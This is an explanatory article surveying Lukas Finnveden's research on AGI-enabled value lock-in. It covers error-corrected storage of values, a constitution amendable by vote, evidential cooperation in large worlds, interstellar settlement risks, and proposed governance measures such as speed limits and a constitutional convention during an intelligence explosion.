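# Lukas Finnveden on lock-in as a risk and an opportunity for the long-term future

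## Who Finnveden is and what lock-in means

Lukas Finnveden researches the long-term effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He is the lead author of *AGI and Lock-in*, an October 2022 report on whether AI could make a society's values and institutions last for millions of years. Lock-in is, roughly, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future has far fewer likely outcomes. In much of his later writing, Finnveden considers what people should do if such events are possible.

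Finnveden earned a degree in computer science at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, then became a research scholar at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for studying large risks to humanity. Finnveden next worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk, and then joined Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Finnveden's profile on the forum LessWrong, which includes comments on events of 2026, lists research analyst at Redwood as the current job. Finnveden is also an affiliate of Forethought, according to its page *Lukas Finnveden*. Forethought is a research organisation that hosts the 2022 report and several of the later pieces.

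Others had discussed the question before the report. In *Value lock-in notes* (2021), the physicist Jess Riedel argued that a stable, goal-directed AI could permanently fix its own goals. Holden Karnofsky relied on the same idea in a series of essays about why this century might be the most important in history. He then named it as one of the series' two weakest points in *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes, 2021). Karnofsky called the treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it linked only to Riedel's informal notes because there was no in-depth technical report to support it.

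*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) is a report of that kind. Parts of it began as an unfinished report that Riedel had prepared at Open Philanthropy. Carl Shulman contributed many of the ideas, and both he and Riedel commented on several drafts. The report's views are therefore joint ones, and Finnveden's own explanation of them comes mostly from an interview a few months after its release. Finnveden did most of the work at the Future of Humanity Institute but had moved to Open Philanthropy by the time the report came out. The title page is dated October 2022, and Finnveden posted the report to the Effective Altruism Forum on the 29th of that month, though one copy ends with a release date of 12 October 2023.

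### The claim

Finnveden and colleagues begin with five views of the very long-term future. The first is that humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years. The second is that Darwinian pressure will drive intelligent life to spread through space and evolve toward maximal reproduction. The third is that moral reflection, meaning continued thinking and argument about what is good, will bring all intelligent life to one higher goal. The fourth is that the choices of intelligent beings will always be too uncertain for anyone to foresee the next thousand years. They defend the fifth view, that people could stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, but in many different forms, and that the form depends on what happens early on. They think the fourth view is unlikely to be right, but they grant that one could reasonably argue for extinction, Darwinian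 expansion or moral convergence as the probable outcome.

They argue that such stability would be made possible by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. In a February 2023 interview with the newsletter Future Matters, Finnveden said that the first system to meet this definition would probably be far above human level at most tasks, though the argument assumes only rough parity.

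The argument starts with storage. Writing preserved far more than memory had, but not enough to work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates. With AGI, an institution could keep a whole mind and put the dilemma to it. That mind might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent years asking the founders about edge cases. Either would be digital, so the institution could protect it with error correction. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each piece of data and go by the majority. If each copy of a bit independently has a one in a hundred chance of corruption, the majority is wrong about three times in ten thousand with three copies, and about once in a hundred thousand with five. The error rate falls exponentially as copies are added. Computation can be protected in much the same way, by running each part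 on several machines and passing on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes on the order of *w* log *w* steps, which is feasible even when *w* is huge. All this assumes that errors strike independently, but an earthquake could destroy every copy in a data centre at once, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world.

A stored goal also needs somebody to act on it. Institutions today depend on people, who have desires of their own. An AGI-based institution could give every essential task to AI systems built to pursue its goal, provided someone solves the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues answer that lock-in requires only an easier version:

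- The systems need be no smarter than humans, so people have a better chance of understanding and checking what they do.
- They can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid faster unaligned rivals.
- Their values need only be close to those of the founders.

Finnveden told Future Matters that this scenario assumes a world coordinated enough, for a time, to have no misaligned systems to compete with. That is a lot to assume, as Finnveden acknowledged, saying that alignment is probably solvable with enough investment but that it is "very unclear" whether people will make that investment.

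Aligned systems might still drift. They have to learn about the world to be useful, and if their values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experience could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim to know how serious this would be, but they describe how an institution could guard against it. For a hard decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, which would have had no new experience to shift its values. It would do better to start many copies, brief each one differently, and compare their conclusions. It could also reset its working systems often to a tested state, and have systems with less exposure to new experience supervise those with more. If some argument reliably unsettled the systems, a sufficiently cautious institution could keep them away from it, in the extreme case by halting all philosophy.

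The claim that many different value systems could be made stable may depend on this last option. Institutions that do pursue philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, wherever they started. If so, Finnveden and his coauthors concede, the claim would hold only for institutions that refuse some lines of inquiry.

"AGI and Lock-in" also discusses defence. It calls an institution "dominant" if it has uncontested military and economic power, any number of stably aligned AI systems, and the aim of staying in control. Natural disasters would pose little threat to such an institution. The paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that, for humans, they carry about a one in ten thousand chance of existential catastrophe per century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants, but AI systems could run on nuclear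 power until the sky cleared. Over one to two billion years, the ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, so an institution would have to settle other solar systems to last longer.

An institution could use surveillance to guard against hostile people, and the authors try to show that even an extreme amount of it would be affordable. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour and provided computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's. The price of computation had been falling by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If those trends continued, an institution could eventually assign one AI watcher to every person using only a small part of its output, though the authors think far less surveillance would probably be enough. They make an exception for alien civilisations, since one might be stronger than the institution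 at first contact, but the models they cite put that contact billions of years away.

### Feasible, not likely

All of this concerns what people could build with AGI, and Finnveden and his coauthors say plainly that whether anyone will is a different question. Their claim about defence is that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power supported its founding and armed it against outside threats. A reader can therefore doubt that the great powers would ever agree to this without disagreeing with the report.

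Finnveden and his co-authors offer a few thoughts on how likely lock-in is. They argue, for example, that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will not leave, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. If the chance were one in ten thousand per year, the odds of having avoided every such state after 100,000 years would be about one in 22,000. An obvious objection is that the chance could dwindle toward zero. They reply that a world in which those states had become permanently unlikely would already have stabilised in at least one respect. This is sound but doesn't prove much, because such a world could still change in almost everything people care about.

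They also suggest that the elaborate machinery may be unnecessary for lock-in. Values might settle without anyone planning it in a world where all the major technologies had been invented, people no longer died of old age, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and no set of values gave its holders a competitive edge. They call this combination "not very unlikely".

Their confidence depends on the step in the argument and the length of time. They regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid. They are less sure about keeping AI systems faithful to a goal, since they know of no credible objection to total stability but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up economic growth and technological progress could stagnate completely, and a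 society that never meets anything new has little reason to change its values. Stability for billions or trillions of years is harder because it requires space travel, and hence some progress, and leaves time for physical events that nobody has predicted. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible. They also say the arguments "fairly robustly" support a probability of at least 20%, which seems meant as a minimum for people who find the case less convincing than they do.

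### Defining lock-in

Extinction is the simplest example of lock-in. Before it happens, an informed person would take seriously many answers to the question of what humans will be doing in a million years. Afterwards, the only answer is that there will be no humans. More generally, an event locks in an important feature of the long-term future if several outcomes for that feature were likely before the event and far fewer are likely after it.

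In Finnveden's interview with Future Matters, the shorthand for lock-in was "predictable stability". Finnveden counted a property of the world as locked in if a highly informed, reasonable observer would think it very likely to hold for a very long time. If anyone's opinion counted, a dictator could lock in a regime just by believing it would last.

Global value lock-in applies this to the values of everyone with power. At first, a civilisation's powerful actors might come to hold any of a wide range of values. Afterwards, only a subset of those values remains possible, and powerful actors are very unlikely to adopt any others. The lock-in is permanent if it lasts as long as the civilisation does. Finnveden and colleagues also apply the term to lock-in that ends sooner, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable humanity's future is. For example, values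 that held for a billion years and then changed when aliens arrived would count.

Under the 2022 definition, several powers with different values could jointly be in a state of lock-in, provided none of them was at all likely to move outside the existing range. Riedel's earlier definition, as summarised in Formation Research's *What is lock-in*, was narrower because it required one AGI with stable values to be at the top of the world order.

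Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, compared several definitions and sided with Finnveden's because it is long-term and neutral between good and bad. Under the group's own version, a feature is locked in if it has stayed constant, within some margin of error, over a long interval. The Great Wall of China qualifies, as do the pyramids of Giza, which have stood for some 4,500 years. This version makes lock-in easier to measure, but it describes only the past, whereas Finnveden's definition concerns what an informed observer could have forecast at the start.

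Finnveden and colleagues set out to replace Ord's definition of lock-in. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, Ord described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Applying this definition requires deciding who might make the change and what options they have, and AI makes both hard to settle. For example, AI systems might administer a constitution and be built to want it left alone. They would have the physical power to amend it but would never do so. Whether the constitution is then impossible to change is debatable, but the answer makes no difference to a forecast of the next million years. Finnveden told Future Matters that it makes little sense in such a case to distinguish sharply between being unable to change something and preferring not to. Defining lock-in in terms of prediction avoids the problem,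 since an informed observer would expect the constitution to last.

Finnveden and colleagues admit that their 2022 definition has a drawback. Suppose a ruler in the first years of AGI orders obedient machines to enforce the ruler's present opinions forever. Suppose another society argues about its values for thousands of years, reaches a view it is very unlikely to abandon, and remains willing to hear new objections. An observer could predict the values of both a million years ahead, so both count as global value lock-in. Yet most people would care that the second society thought hard first and could still change its mind. Ord's wording partly captures that difference because it focuses on whether change is possible. The 2022 definition does not capture it, so calling something locked in under that definition is not a criticism. Finnveden and colleagues count locked-in bad values as a possible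 existential catastrophe and lasting protection for basic human rights as a possible good.

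## When lasting values would be good or bad

Finnveden and colleagues ask in the second section of their 2022 report whether building highly stable institutions would be good. Locking in bad values could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, but people who want human rights or liberal democracy to survive for thousands of years also need some kind of stability. Refusing to make anything permanent would not keep the future open, because even a small yearly chance of bad lock-in adds up over time, and permanently removing that chance would itself require something very stable.

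The philosopher William MacAskill similarly argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He called this the "lock-in paradox". In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he wrote that if lock-in will happen anyway, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values, but that removing the risk altogether would be better still. Removing the risk without causing lock-in is hard, because an institution strong enough to do so would have to rule out some values permanently, and if it ruled out enough of them, that would be lock-in under the 2022 definition.

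### A constitution that only a vote can change

The report suggests an institution that only a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, could alter. For example, a world government could adopt a constitution that bans torture, protects free speech and lets voters amend any article by a two-thirds majority. It would train an AI system to understand the text and to want it enforced, and would build every police and military machine to obey it. MacAskill describes nearly this arrangement in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). The government would protect the AI with the same spare copies and resets that the 2022 report proposes, and MacAskill compares reloading the original to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what they meant.

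No soldiers would follow a general who wanted to overthrow this government. But if two-thirds of voters chose to extend free speech to digital minds, the machines would enforce the new text as faithfully as they had enforced the old one.

If the article on amendments were deleted, the training, the copies and the checks would all work as well as before, but they would protect the founders' opinions forever. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their middle course might need some of the same procedures as locking in specific values, but say its builders must leave out any parts that would prevent progress. In this example the two societies differ by one article in a long legal text, and whoever controls the drafting could quietly drop it.

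Keeping the article also creates difficulties. If the constitution lets voters abolish voting, one bad election could end change permanently, but if it doesn't, the voting rule is itself locked in and later generations can't replace it with something better. MacAskill also expects that after AGI most new beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody chose, and that a dictator could design a population that sincerely endorses the regime. With such an electorate, free elections could be held every year without changing anything.

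Moral reflection would be even harder to write into law, because the machines would have to distinguish it from drift. If the institution shielded them from unsettling arguments to prevent drift, it might also shut out good moral arguments. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes of mind are legitimate, and the report's discussion of desirability doesn't specify who should.

### Stability by degrees

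Finnveden and colleagues expect that at least some people will want a good deal of stability. Some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence, but people can also have benign reasons for wanting stability. A libertarian group might want permanent limits on interference with personal freedom. People who haven't decided what future they want might want to guarantee their descendants good conditions for thinking about it, and almost everyone might want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation.

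A society with AGI could be so rich that people could pay for stability and still live in great material comfort, so the cost may not deter them. Some people would always see more resources as better and would give the distant future full weight. They would presumably care most about how humanity uses the resources of space, so they would have even more reason to pay.

A dominant power could also build this stability in stages. It could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few centuries. Its engineers would learn how to build more stable AI along the way. Its leaders could secure peace before deciding which values to keep, then spend hundreds of years becoming more confident in their views and less likely to abandon them. Values could therefore become extremely stable without anyone deciding to lock them in.

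Leaders might move toward lock-in just to protect themselves. AGI could speed up the technical and social processes that cause wars and shifts of power, so that a person might live through many upheavals in a single year. Rulers who wanted only to survive and stay in office for a normal lifetime would then need a much more stable society than today's. They might enforce treaties centrally and continuously vet important AI systems. Once these measures were in place, making the arrangement last a hundred or a thousand times longer might take little extra effort.

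If all of humanity takes part in the decisions, gradual stabilisation resembles the "long reflection" that Ord and MacAskill have discussed, in which people first make themselves safe from catastrophe and then deliberate about what to do with the universe. MacAskill thought it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that a small group in power could follow the same path. A junta of twelve, for example, might secure its rule for thirty years and then for three hundred, without ever giving its opponents an obvious moment to resist. Its members might argue honestly about ethics the whole time and still settle on values that nobody else had any part in choosing.

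In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), a reply to MacAskill's book, the economist Robin Hanson warned that any central power strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might fix the world's values through its own dominance. Competition might also make values converge eventually, but he guessed that central regulation would do it much faster. He suspected that many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose an open contest. He also doubted that expert deliberation had done much to change values in the past.

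Hanson separately objected that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and software rots even though it never ages. The 2022 report, which lists Hanson's reply among earlier discussions, can answer this objection because its argument relies on error correction, resets and supervision as well as long life. Its answer to the worry about central power is weaker. A voting rule restrains a dominant institution only if the institution's AI systems respect the rule, and the people who build those systems would gain the most from an exception.

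### Compromise between rivals

Several factions could share central power. Finnveden and colleagues think disagreement between powerful groups is a much larger obstacle to lock-in than cost, and they speculate that AI could help groups with different values cooperate.

In an invented example, two states dispute resources worth 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 20 units. Fighting is therefore worth 40 units to each side on average, while an equal split is worth 50. They may fight anyway, because each expects the other to break the agreement once it is strong enough to take everything. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. With AGI, the two states could jointly design AI systems whose goal represents both sides' interests and give those systems enough military power to enforce the agreement, so neither state would have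 to trust the other's future leaders.

MacAskill describes a similar treaty in the Forethought essay. Each side must be able to verify that all military and police AI in both countries is loyal to the treaty, which would depend on advances in reading the internal workings of AI systems. Even a perfectly enforced treaty would protect only the interests its makers put into it. If neither state cared how it treated digital workers, the treaty wouldn't protect them.

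### Whether reflection leads to agreement

The argument so far assumes that different starting values lead to different futures, but Finnveden and colleagues caution that they might not. Most humans might reach fairly similar ideas about what is good if they thought for long enough. It is also possible that almost nobody would build an institution with a goal its founders could never revise. Philosophical institutions might converge if some form of moral realism is true, that is, if there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion.

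If convergence were very strong, it would matter much less who held power at the start, provided they kept thinking. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like this. On that view, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future, because they would eventually work out what was good and want to bring it about.

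MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree. They argue that people agree about goods like health and wealth today partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, those who want as much pleasure as possible and those who want their preferences satisfied will begin to want very different lives. They add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could diverge much more as they reflect further, just as two walkers who start at the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

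MacAskill and Moorhouse also take little reassurance from past moral progress. People today judge that progress by the values it produced, so it naturally looks like improvement. Much of it also happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed never to complain wouldn't do. The walking comparison leaves out the possibility that the walkers are heading for the same landmark, in which case they would end up together however far they went. But anyone who relies on convergence needs a reason to think that such a landmark exists and that people will want to reach it.

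MacAskill and Moorhouse think a mostly great future is more likely to come from partial agreement and trade between people who still disagree. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from less than 1% in the 2022 book. In the companion essay on path-dependence, MacAskill estimates that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. If that is roughly right, early choices matter a great deal, but most of the uncertainty will remain after them.

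### Cooperation at a distance

The 2022 report mentions one other possible cause of convergence, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Finnveden, then employed by Open Philanthropy, examined ECL's implications in an August 2023 blog post that gave personal views, not the organization's.

Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017, and an example with twins illustrates it. Suppose you and your identical twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you decides whether to give up a little so that the other gains a lot. You can't influence your twin, but because you think alike, your decision to give is strong evidence that your twin gives too. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so it recommends giving. Suppose also that the universe is so large that it contains huge numbers of agents who reason much as you do but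 have different values, all too far away ever to send you a signal. If you help their values here, you gain evidence that they help yours where they are. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) describes the result as gains from trade for all, even without causal contact between the parties.

Finnveden's conclusions apply to people who care about what happens in those distant places, and who would care about it more than anything nearby if they could affect enough of it. Such people should worry somewhat less about which impartial value system wins control of future resources. Finnveden did not think this changed much in practice, because rivalries between AI companies, or between the United States and China, are not mainly contests between impartial value systems. Finnveden's opinions about these rivalries depended more on who was likely to cause a catastrophe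 and who might help create a thoughtful and reasonably impartial society.

The idea mattered more in practice for two groups who think mainly about the long-term future, one hoping to create a great deal of good and the other trying to prevent suffering. Finnveden estimated that a person's decisions provide at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same values, so the person should give the others' values at least 10% as much weight as their own.

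In a hypothetical example, a donor can fund one of two projects. Project A produces 10 units of good by the donor's values and none by another group's, while project B produces 6 units by the donor's values and 50 by the other group's. A donor who ignores the other group's values picks A. If the donor gives those values a weight of 10%, B is worth 6 + 0.1 × 50 = 11, so the donor should pick B. The projects are worth the same at a weight of 8%, and at 1% B is worth only 6.5. This calculation assumes that both groups' gains can be measured in the same units, which is itself difficult. Treutlein treats the choice of a fair compromise as a bargaining problem in which nobody knows exactly what the others value.

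Finnveden was unsure about the 10%. The argument for cooperating is much the same whatever your values are, which suggests that your response to it is evidence about how everyone else who considers it will respond. But it may mostly be evidence about people who are especially like you, and sharing your values may be part of being like you. Finnveden called the subject speculative and did not claim confidence in any particular conclusion.

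DiGiovanni (2025) later developed this doubt into a full objection. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* sketches a model of decision-making in which people's choices plausibly correlate much more with those of people who share their values. If so, the weight on other values could be tiny, and the donor would go back to project A. DiGiovanni thinks the problem affects humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too. A forum post, *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, accepts the theory but objects that acting on it takes a lot of knowledge. A person would need to have distant counterparts with different values, then find out what those values are, how common each is, and what would serve them. The post argues that the case for thinking anyone can do this rests on very questionable premises.

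These objections weaken the parts of Finnveden's post that bear on lock-in less, because a person could accept those parts and reject ECL entirely. Finnveden wanted to leave most questions about what humanity should eventually do to a competent and healthy later civilisation, which would know more about ECL and other value systems, and noted that people already had good reason to want such a civilisation. But some mistakes had to be prevented sooner. For example, people or early AI systems might rush into binding commitments to gain an advantage in bargaining. Finnveden also thought it more promising to promote good principles of ethical deliberation, or to change how people behave in the near term, than to campaign for highly specific values in the hope of shaping the distant future.

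### Law for settlers

Leaving questions to later generations works only if those generations can still act together, and space settlement might prevent that. One example of lock-in from the 2022 report is that many independent groups set off in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently impossible.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Effective Altruism Forum, 18 June 2025), JordanStone argued that settling the galaxy could eventually be fatal. A galactic civilisation would contain a vast number of independent groups, any of which might release self-replicating weapons or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread at the speed of light. Over enough time, even a tiny chance per group would make such a catastrophe nearly certain.

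Finnveden replied on 29 June that settlement would probably not doom the long-term future. He argued that people would probably find ways to deal with a predictable danger, such as sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them doing forbidden things. Another commenter had already suggested such monitors. Finnveden added that travel between stars is so slow and difficult that very capable AI would probably come first and have plenty of time to work out solutions, provided people had solved alignment.

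Finnveden thought that even without coordination, the danger was smaller than JordanStone claimed, because defence might be easier than attack. An attacker many light years away has to concentrate energy on a tiny target, which the defender can keep moving unpredictably. Finnveden put the chance that attackers have the advantage in space at under 50%, without much confidence, and was particularly concerned about vacuum decay. JordanStone answered that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden disagreed, noting that physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter.

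JordanStone shared the hope that people would find solutions but feared that they might send ships before they were wise enough, because a single mission that kept founding colonies would be hard to catch. The monitors would therefore have to leave with the first ships, carrying laws already written. They would also need a rule for changing those laws, and counting a vote that included settlers around other stars would take years.

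## Project lists for a period of very fast change

In November 2023 Finnveden published a memo on problems that advanced AI could cause even if people solve alignment. Finnveden wrote it for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting about building the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The organisers wanted to know which topics besides alignment might become more important as AI improved. Finnveden's examples included the moral value of AI systems, whether governments could keep up with explosive growth (tens of times faster than today's), and the danger that AI would derail human deliberation.

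Deliberation could go wrong in several ways. AI might become so persuasive that people believe whatever its owners want them to believe. People might use AI to make commitments they can't undo, or to lock in values they haven't thought through. They might also lose their incentive to think well. Today people with false beliefs tend to lose influence, as when a merchant misjudges the market and loses money. If AI systems managed everyone's affairs, a rich person could believe almost anything without becoming poorer.

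Finnveden thought it easy to defend the view that this problem puts 10% of the value of the future at stake, even without misaligned AI or another obvious catastrophe, and thought a much higher figure would be reasonable. The 10% is a judgement that Finnveden doesn't support with a calculation. Finnveden estimated that effective altruists had put less than ten person-years into the problem in the context of very fast technological progress, and knew of no very relevant work elsewhere. Finnveden found it "very unclear" whether more work would help, but saw this as a reason to try, because so little had been done that much of the value of early research would come from learning whether the problem can be solved at all.

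### Why not leave it to AI?

Finnveden gave several replies to the objection that aligned AI will solve these problems later. On this view, thinking will soon be plentiful, so people shouldn't spend scarce hours on the problems now. He called the argument "pretty good" but not overwhelming.

The problems might arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, AI might become very good at persuasion before it becomes good at working out how to protect people from it. In *Project ideas: Epistemics* (2024), Finnveden added a reason to expect this order. Current AI methods learn best where feedback is strong. Engineers find out fairly quickly whether a new technology works, but it is much harder to tell whether advice on governing it was good.

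Some actions also take time, however good the advice is. Even with excellent AI advice, the world's nations might be unable to agree on a form of global governance in less than a month. An early warning could give them years. This is probably the hardest reply to answer, because the delay comes from people, and smarter AI wouldn't necessarily remove it.

Finnveden also argued that people who write about a problem early can shape the discussion and gain credibility. That is true, but writing early helps people with bad proposals as much as people with good ones. A related reply is that people who think there is a broadly acceptable solution may join a coalition to secure it, while people who have no idea what is coming may seize power just to have some control over the outcome. A credible plan could therefore do some good before anyone carries it out. Finally, alignment might not go well enough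 for people to hand these questions to AI, in which case they would need a backup plan made without its help.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains very similar arguments. They accept that people should leave some work, such as searching for new drugs, to later AI, but they also point to problems that come early, opportunities that close and treaties that take years to negotiate. Finnveden had thanked both of them for discussions or comments on the 2024 project lists, but that doesn't establish who thought of which argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest delaying some problems until AI can help. For example, nations could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now.

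### Governance at thirty times the speed

On 3 January 2024 Finnveden followed the memo with a series of project lists, *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (Forethought, 2024). The lists cover governance, epistemics (how people form beliefs and whether those beliefs are true), the sentience and rights of digital minds, backup plans for misaligned AI, and AI that cooperates well. "Few of the ideas in these posts are original to me," Finnveden wrote, crediting conversations with many people, including Shulman.

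In *Project Ideas: Governance During Explosive Technological Growth* (Forethought, 2024), Finnveden considers what would happen if technology advanced 30 times as fast as it does now. The figure comes from world output, which grows by about 3% a year and would be growing roughly 30 times as fast if it doubled in one year. At that speed, a century of technology would arrive in three years and four months, less than a single US presidential term. His examples of what might come too fast include cheap nuclear weapons, small deadly drones and machines that read minds.

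People would not speed up to match the pace of events. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. At the pace Finnveden considers, the crisis would last about ten hours.

Finnveden wanted researchers to argue publicly for or against the claim that explosive growth is likely and dangerous, but recognised that a persuasive case might encourage countries to race for it. Finnveden thought the world might already be in an unfortunate middle position, where everyone believes that AI brings power but nobody expects growth fast enough to frighten them. On balance, Finnveden thought it better for people to see what was coming.

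#### Slowing down together

One proposal in the governance list is a norm against a "first strike" intelligence explosion, in which a company or country unilaterally sets off a rapid rise in AI capability by having AI do AI research. This could leave every other nation powerless. Under the norm, a country could go ahead only if someone else had already started or a majority of other nations agreed. The norm would settle little besides who must consent, so most later choices would stay open. But companies already use AI in their research, and an intelligence explosion may have no clear starting point, so a government that suspected a rival had started could claim it was free to begin.

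Finnveden also suggests a speed limit, under which technology and the economy would never grow more than five times as fast as in 2023. A century of technological progress would then take twenty years. Growth would still be around 15% a year, which doubles output about every five years. The limit would give people nearly seventeen more years to make the same decisions. But a permanent limit would itself be a form of lock-in, and somebody would need the power to enforce it forever. Nations could avoid this by agreeing to a limit that expires unless they renew it.

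A third possibility is a constitutional convention, which nations would call once AI reached some level of capability. Finnveden sketches one with 1,000 delegates, drawn from nations in proportion to population, and a first round lasting a year. The delegates would use approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many options as they like and the option with the most votes wins. Governments might pick the delegates, or they might be chosen by lottery, as in a citizens' assembly.

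With a world population of about eight billion, each delegate would represent about eight million people. India would send about 175 delegates and the United States about 40. The United States would have around 4% of the votes on what its own AI companies could do, and it is hard to see why it would agree to that while it was ahead. Time would also be a problem, because if technology kept advancing at 30 times the normal speed, 30 years' worth of normal progress would happen during the first round. At five times the normal speed, only five years' worth would happen, so the convention would work much better alongside a speed limit.

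The convention's delegates could keep choices open or close them. Finnveden wants them to consider both how to get through the rest of the intelligence explosion and what to do afterwards. If they agreed only on temporary rules and a date for the next round, they would leave the larger questions to people with more time. If they chose a permanent world constitution enforced by AI systems, the decisions of a majority formed in one hurried year might bind people for millennia.

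None of these arrangements would work well unless countries could verify that their rivals were slowing down too. Finnveden calls this "a big open problem". Possible approaches include designing computer chips that can't be used to train AI, so that governments could restrict the chips that can without disrupting everything else, and having the United States and China monitor each other closely. Countries could also run a joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, but each would risk the others leaking its work or tampering with the training data.

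#### Promises and threats

Finnveden thinks even "dubiously enforceable promises" could help until verification improves. The US Congress might pass a law promising not to use powerful AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, by force or superhuman persuasion. It might also promise those countries a say in what the world does with AI. A later Congress could repeal the law, but Finnveden thinks passing it would still make the United States somewhat more likely to behave as promised. The promises would be hard to draft because they would have to mean something in extreme situations and still win votes from politicians who doubt such situations will arise.

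Most of these promises would preserve other countries' ability to take part in later decisions. Finnveden also considers a default division of future resources that nations could change only by broad agreement. Fixing this default early might calm countries that fear getting nothing, but the countries it favours could then block a fairer division.

Better tools for combining people's preferences would lock in less, since they would only inform a decision. Finnveden hopes that during an intelligence explosion they could show more accurately what different constitutions would recommend, making it harder for leaders to dismiss what people want. Anthropic used one existing tool, the online opinion-gathering platform Polis, when exploring what principles to give its AI. But someone must still choose whom to count and how to weigh their answers. If people can copy digital minds as easily as software,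 one person, one vote would reward whoever makes the most copies. In the memo, Finnveden asked whether the world could wait to create billions of minds that deserve political rights, at least while governments still rely on that rule.

Threats are harder to deal with. Finnveden notes that Kennedy put the risk of the Cuban missile crisis escalating to war at between one in three and one in two, and expects such risks to rise when countries have new weapons and no settled norms for using them. AI could also let a government commit itself to a threat by programming an aligned AI system to carry it out and then handing that system control.

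Suppose two states claim the same asteroid. If both compromise, each gains 5. If one insists and the other gives way, the one that insists gains 8 and the other gains 2. If both insist, they fight and each loses 100. A state that knows its rival can't back down does best to give way, so each has a reason to be first to hand the decision to a machine that will never yield. If both do this at the same time, they go to war although neither wanted to.

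Finnveden describes traditional game theory's main advice as committing to something crazy before your opponent does, and would rather people didn't make future decisions that way. One alternative is to agree on norms in advance. Situations like this often have several stable outcomes, and people's expectations of each other determine which one happens, so a well-known norm can change what it is rational to do. Finnveden's example of such a norm is never to do something specifically because someone else doesn't want it. This would rule out many threats, but it might also rule out economic sanctions and criminal punishment, and Finnveden leaves open whether it should rule those out.

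Such a norm would keep choices open by discouraging early commitments that could close them permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that nations could make AI-enforced agreements that last indefinitely even if both sides come to regret them. The same technology could also enforce useful treaties, which a complete ban on binding commitments would rule out.

Finnveden thought the most useful contribution might be to notice problems before other people do. That could mean publishing a long list of questions that AI companies should have answers to, such as what they would do if they could launch an intelligence explosion alone. Researchers could also put these questions to the companies' current AI systems and publish the replies.

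### Better thinking, early

Conventions and votes depend on the judgement of the people taking part. Finnveden's epistemics list covers using AI to improve that judgement and keeping AI from making it worse. One worry is that people will rely on AI assistants to choose what they read. This could protect them from manipulation, but some might ask their assistants to block arguments for views they find reprehensible. If one of those views is correct, they may never find out. Communities might pressure their members to use such filters. People would then shield themselves much as the cautious institution in the 2022 report shields its AI systems, even if nobody planned a stable society.

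Finnveden argues that such mistakes might not correct themselves. People with poor judgement may be unable to recognise a better way of thinking, or may choose whichever method lets them keep their current opinions. Ethics is especially vulnerable because it has few objective standards. Someone who has reflected badly for years might sincerely approve of how they did it.

Reputation could also make early choices persist. An organisation that starts using AI for careful, transparent research now could build a track record that later rivals would struggle to match. Finnveden compares such an organisation to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it publishes its reasoning in detail.

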